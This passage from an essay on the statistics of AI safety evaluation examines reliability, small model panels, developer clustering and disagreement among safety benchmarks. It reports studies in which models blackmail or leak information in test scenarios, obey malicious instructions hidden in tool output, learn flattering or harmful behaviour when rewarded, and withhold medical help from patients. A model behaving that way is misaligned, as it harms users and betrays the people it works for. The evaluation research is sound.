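| Eshuijs and colleagues | 11 | Published capability and safety scores | Harmful behaviour after training | Three training runs per setting; human check of the judge |
| Gringras, *IatroBench* | 5 | Intensity of safety training | Extra help withheld from patients | Agreement between judges |
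| Gringras, *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 6 | Four safety benchmarks | The same benchmarks inside scaffolds | Reliability of a composite score |
| *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* | 53 | Each benchmark in turn | The other benchmarks | Comparison with older rankings of three models |

In the top three rows, the score and the outcome come from separate runs on different questions, so they share little noise. The scaffolding study uses the same questions for both, and many of the 56 benchmarks share an LLM judge.

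The studies also inform different estimands. Eshuijs and colleagues give every model the same training, so their correlations are evidence about δ, the change in an intervention's effect per point of an earlier score. The ranking in *IatroBench* stands in for a true score, so its correlation is evidence about the sign of β, the effect per point. The correlation between knowledge and misbehaviour is also evidence about β, but it also reflects every other difference between more and less knowledgeable models. The other two studies mainly inform the reliability λ, because they show how far different safety benchmarks measure the same true score.

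### What a correlation of −0.45 on 21 models can show

Each model in the audit made 100 decisions in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone or leak information. Its safety score was the share of decisions in which it did neither. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between knowledge and this safety score was −0.45, so the more knowledgeable models tended to blackmail or leak more often.

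Noise in the outcome weakens a correlation too, unlike a regression slope. If λx is the reliability of the score and λy that of the outcome, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(λx λy)

and dividing by the square root corrects the estimate. The formula is exact for ordinary correlations, given independent noise, and approximate for rank correlations.

Wang and colleagues split each test into halves, correlated the halves and adjusted the result because each half is shorter than the full test. This gave a reliability of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.97 for GPQA, but only 0.70 for the misalignment score. The halves of the misalignment test were the blackmail scenarios and the leaking scenarios. With a reliability of 0.97 for knowledge, the corrected correlation between knowledge and misalignment is −0.45/√(0.97 × 0.70) = −0.45/0.82 = −0.55.

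The audit's standard errors imply a much smaller correction. A model's misalignment score had a typical standard error of 4 points, and the standard deviation across models was 26 points, which gives a reliability of 1 − (4/26)² = 0.98 and a corrected correlation of −0.46. The standard error covers only the randomness of a model's decisions within these scenarios, while the reliability of 0.70 also counts the difference between blackmail and leaking as noise. A researcher interested in misbehaviour generally should prefer 0.70, although it is a rough estimate because it is based on only two kinds of scenario.

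Neither correction makes up for having only 21 models. The usual approximate interval for a correlation r uses the transformation

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = −0.45 and n = 21, z is −0.485 with a standard error of 0.236, and converting the ends of its 95% interval back gives correlations from −0.74 to −0.02. This calculation treats the models as independent and the ranks as ordinary normal data. Wang and colleagues resampled the models instead and got an interval from −0.85 to +0.09, which includes zero.

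Dividing by 0.82 scales the estimate and its interval by the same factor, so the correction cannot make an unclear result clear. The approximate interval becomes −0.90 to −0.03. The resampled interval becomes −1.03 to +0.11, although a correlation cannot be below −1.

Reducing noise in the scores before the analysis lets a study use fewer models. If the true correlation is −0.55 and noise weakens it to −0.45, a study needs about 36 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 24 if the scores had no noise. Reducing the noise in the misalignment score would mean testing many more kinds of scenario, since repeating the same ones would barely change the result.

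Wang and colleagues then added newer models in two stages.

| Panel | Models | Correlation of knowledge with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | −0.45 |
| First addition | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second addition | 13 | +0.01 |
| Both additions | 19 | +0.07 |
| All | 40 | −0.16 |

The interval for the correlation across all 40 models runs from −0.54 to +0.22. These results do not show that the relation has disappeared in newer models. The correlation rose by 0.27 (after rounding) from the original panel to the full one, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. Even if all the models were independent, a gap as large as the one between the 21 older and 19 newer models would arise by chance about one time in nine. If the true correlation is −0.16, detecting it reliably would take about 300 models.

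The full panel includes the models that prompted the follow-up, so it is not an independent test of the original result either. Before the second stage, the team predicted that the correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44.

An earlier finding from the same project shows that a very small panel can mislead. Across seven models, the ability to recognise harmless agent behaviour had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing or failing harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 had an absolute correlation of at least 0.5, about the share expected by chance if the two measures were unrelated.

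### Models from one developer carry less information

The interval from −0.74 to −0.02 assumes that each model adds independent evidence. Models from one developer often share training data, methods and safety policies, so a second model from the same family partly repeats what the first one showed. For a correlation close to zero, the effective number of models is roughly

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × s_x × s_y]

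where s_x and s_y are the shares of the variance in score and outcome that lie between families, and m is the family size averaged over models, so that large families count more. The original 21 models came from nine developers, six of them from OpenAI, which gives an m of about 3.4. If half the variance in both knowledge and safety lies between developers, the panel carries about as much information as 13 independent models. The interval around −0.45 then runs from about −0.80 to +0.13.

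The precision of the correlation depends on how much developers differ in both safety and capability. If developers differed greatly in safety but each had the same mix of more and less knowledgeable models, the correlation would lose little precision. A panel with one developer's strong models and another's weak ones is much worse, because a difference in policy between the two companies can look like an effect of capability.

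Models in the same family are related, so researchers can resample whole families instead of single models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* does this for its 53 models, which belong to 31 families. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, and eight or nine developers are few.

Developers differ in ways that knowledge scores do not explain. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety ranks of 33 models for knowledge and compared the seven developers with at least three models each. Developers accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in misalignment and 57% in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Among models with similar knowledge, o3-mini had a misalignment safety score of 0.99, Grok-4.3 had 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.19. The gap could come from safety training or from differences in the ability to act as an agent, which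 MMLU and GPQA do not test.

Comparing models from the same developer removes the effect of policies that all of that developer's models share. Here are the correlations between knowledge and safety for the six developers with at least four models.

| Developer | Jailbreak safety | Misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
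| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | 30 |

Even the correlation of −1.00 for Mistral is weak evidence, because if knowledge and safety were unrelated, four models would still line up in exactly that order one time in 24. The averages are a fairer summary, and they show little sign that a developer's more knowledgeable models are either safer or less safe.

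### Ceilings and missing answers

A test cannot rank models that all get the top score. Wang and colleagues had this problem with AIM, a role-play prompt that asks the model to answer as a character without scruples. When they used AIM with 50 forbidden requests, 11 of 22 models refused every request. A model that refuses all 50 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so a safe model and a very safe one can get the same score.

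When the audit averaged three jailbreak templates, no model still had the maximum score, and the knowledge-adjusted correlation between jailbreak safety and safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, rose from +0.50 to +0.72. Ties at the top probably explain only a small part of that rise, because a tie for first place among half the models should shrink a rank correlation by only about 6%. The templates also differ in what they measure. In the same set of runs, the AIM template correlated with AgentHarm at +0.44, and the other two at +0.62 and +0.70.

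When models score near 100%, a test can look precise but still have low reliability, because the spread of true scores shrinks along with the standard errors. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* drops four benchmarks on which the top and median models were less than 0.05 apart on a normalised scale. Using harder questions works better than adding more easy ones, which separate the models slowly.

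Missing answers can distort scores more than chance error does. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools, and its usual score ignores responses that the scoring program cannot read. Llama-3.1-8B gave 116 readable responses out of 300 and scored 32% on those. Its score would be 12% if every unreadable response counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More knowledgeable models tended to give a larger share of readable responses (correlation +0.55). This kind of error does not average to zero at every true score, so neither a longer test nor a reliability correction removes it.

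### Why safety benchmarks rank models differently

Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, because models' rankings on these benchmarks correlate strongly with their capability rankings. If so, safety scores could be rising because capability is rising. A later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, also finds that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, though, the correlation with capability is negative, so more capable models score worse.

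The correlation between safety and capability scores can depend on how researchers score the safety test. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.71 between MMLU, a capability test, and R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records. The correlation was only +0.16 when they used specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe. On their first nine models, the correlation between MMLU and specificity had been +0.85.

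R-Judge's official score, F1, also shows that a score can be reliable even when its scoring rule is bad. Its split-half reliability was 0.96, yet a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, above five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Reliability measures only how consistently a test orders the models.

The three agent benchmarks that most models completed rank models differently on safety. R-Judge specificity correlated at +0.30 with InjecAgent and +0.02 with AgentHarm, and InjecAgent correlated at −0.33 with AgentHarm. Noise from the choice of questions cannot explain this, because all three scores had split-half reliabilities of at least 0.96. Correcting for that noise only changes the −0.33 to −0.34. Each model ran only once, so the reliabilities don't account for variation between runs, but that variation would have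 to be very large to hide strong agreement between the benchmarks.

AgentHarm and R-Judge measure different behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models (0.89) and the worst R-Judge specificity (0.04). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well by failing, which may partly explain the contrast between these two results.

A second safety benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for a second run of the first one, because the corrections described earlier require a second measurement of the same true score. If a researcher used AgentHarm as an instrument for R-Judge, the covariance in the denominator would be close to zero and the estimate could take almost any value.

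AgentHarm and the jailbreak test agree much better, with a correlation of +0.72. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, and both use graders from OpenAI, so shared grading errors could have raised the correlation. When the audit replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation was still +0.67. The correlation is highly uncertain, however, as resampling the eight developers gives an interval from +0.17 to +0.97.

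*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* finds weak agreement on a larger scale, comparing 48 benchmarks (after exclusions) grouped by the concept each is meant to measure. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often near or below zero. Capability benchmarks agreed much more consistently. A word like "bias" may cover several distinct properties, so the paper does not attribute the low correlations to poor construction.

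Shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than shared concept did. In a regression on all pairs of benchmarks from three concepts, the coefficient was 0.275 for the same format and 0.138 for the same concept. When the regression distinguished formats only by whether an LLM judge did the scoring, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero. An LLM judge's preferences could produce this pattern, as could a real difference between choosing an answer from a list and writing one.

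The paper's check against HELM, an older benchmark collection, provides limited information because it compares only three models. Rankings agreed at 0.74 on average over ten benchmarks, but two rankings of three models would match exactly by chance one time in six.

An average across safety benchmarks may not be a stable score if the benchmarks measure different things. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a forum post about the scaffolding study, estimated the reliability of any composite safety index from the study's data at 0.000, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.752, and concluded that no such index could be reliable. The interval was too wide to support that conclusion. The October 2026 version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives an estimate of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and says that the data do not prove the reliability is zero. This version also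 excludes 2,000 sycophancy answers that had been attributed to Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The study analysed 60,112 responses, but the interval for reliability is wide because the responses came from only six models. Suppose a composite index correlates at −0.45 with a perfectly measured outcome. Correcting for a reliability of 0.251 would give −0.90, correcting for 0.879 would give −0.48, and correcting for any reliability below about 0.20 would give an impossible value beyond −1. Researchers cannot usefully correct the correlation when the reliability is this uncertain.

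### What rankings suggest about interventions

Eshuijs and colleagues studied which models learn harmful behaviour when training rewards it. They trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments, with three runs in each. In every environment, half of the simulated users preferred short-sighted or flattering answers. The outcome was how much more harmfully the model came to treat those users than the others. In this table, a positive correlation means that higher-scoring models learned more harmful behaviour.

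| Score before training | Therapy chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| Capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy test (higher is less sycophantic) | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |

These correlations are large enough to stand out even with 11 models. The approximate formula gives an interval of 0.65 to 0.97 around +0.90, but the real uncertainty is greater because five of the models come from the Qwen family. The reversal between environments matters more than any single figure. A study of therapy chatbots alone would have suggested that larger models are safer to train this way, and a study of general advice alone the opposite.

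The sycophancy result is harder to interpret. Eshuijs and colleagues call sycophancy the one safety benchmark that predicts the harm, and only in certain environments. But in the advice environment, capability predicts the harm just as well. The two scores' correlations with the harm are +0.90 and −0.87, which is only possible if the scores have a correlation of −0.57 or stronger with each other across these 11 models. It is therefore barely possible to separate an effect of sycophancy from one of capability in this panel. The study also tests seven safety benchmarks in three environments, and about one of these 21 correlations would look significant by chance.

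Its experiments are better evidence about causes. When the researchers told the general-advice chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models were no longer more harmful. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models with no previous safety training in the therapy environment. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while safety-trained models of the same size learned little or no harmful behavior. This comparison changes the training while holding size fixed, which a correlation across the 11 models cannot do.

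To study the effect of safety training, *IatroBench* ranks six models from least to most safety-trained. Gringras set the order from public information before collecting the main data, so it is free of the evaluation's noise. It would still fail as an instrumental variable, because each model comes from a different company and the companies differ in much more than safety training.

Each medical case has two versions, in which either a patient about to run out of a sedative asks how to taper the dose or a psychiatrist asks on a patient's behalf. Claude Opus 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much essential help it left out, and the outcome is the patient's score minus the doctor's. Across 22 pairs of cases and five models, the average difference was +0.38, so patients got less help.

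The gap's rank correlation with safety training was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.79 to +0.85. With five models, only a correlation of about 0.90 or more would have been significant. The estimate is also fragile in ways that the interval leaves out:

- **Near ties.** Llama 4 had a gap of 0.38 and DeepSeek V3.2 one of 0.37. Swapping those two would double the correlation to 0.20.
- **The judge.** Opus graded its own answers and had the largest gap, 0.65. When Gemini 3 Flash graded another set of responses, Opus's gap was 0.06 and Llama 4's was 0.83. Llama 4 is the least safety-trained model on the list, so if its gap is the largest, the correlation cannot be above zero.
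- **Blank answers.** Gringras excluded GPT-5.2, as planned, because it often returned nothing to doctors. With GPT-5.2 included, the correlation would be −0.09 if blanks count as complete failures and +0.49 if they are left out.

The result therefore says almost nothing about whether safety training makes models withhold help, in either direction.

In the scaffolding study, the effect of an intervention depended on the model. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. On a sycophancy test, it cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes are far too large to be explained by regression to the mean, which also tends to lower high scores and raise low ones. With 500 questions per model and baseline scores this far apart, reliability is about 0.98, so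 Opus's score should have fallen by only about 0.3 points on a retest.

The scaffold may instead have changed what the test measures. Gringras found that splitting the question usually removed the multiple-choice options before the model worked on its parts. In a separate experiment, asking the sycophancy questions in open-ended form, with a different scoring method, raised the average score by 19.6 points and changed which model ranked first. Treating Llama 4's gain as a safety benefit of the scaffold would therefore conflate a change of format with a change of behaviour. A more direct check is to keep the options in every part of the split question. According to the forum post, this recovered between 40% and 89% of the safety score lost under map-reduce.
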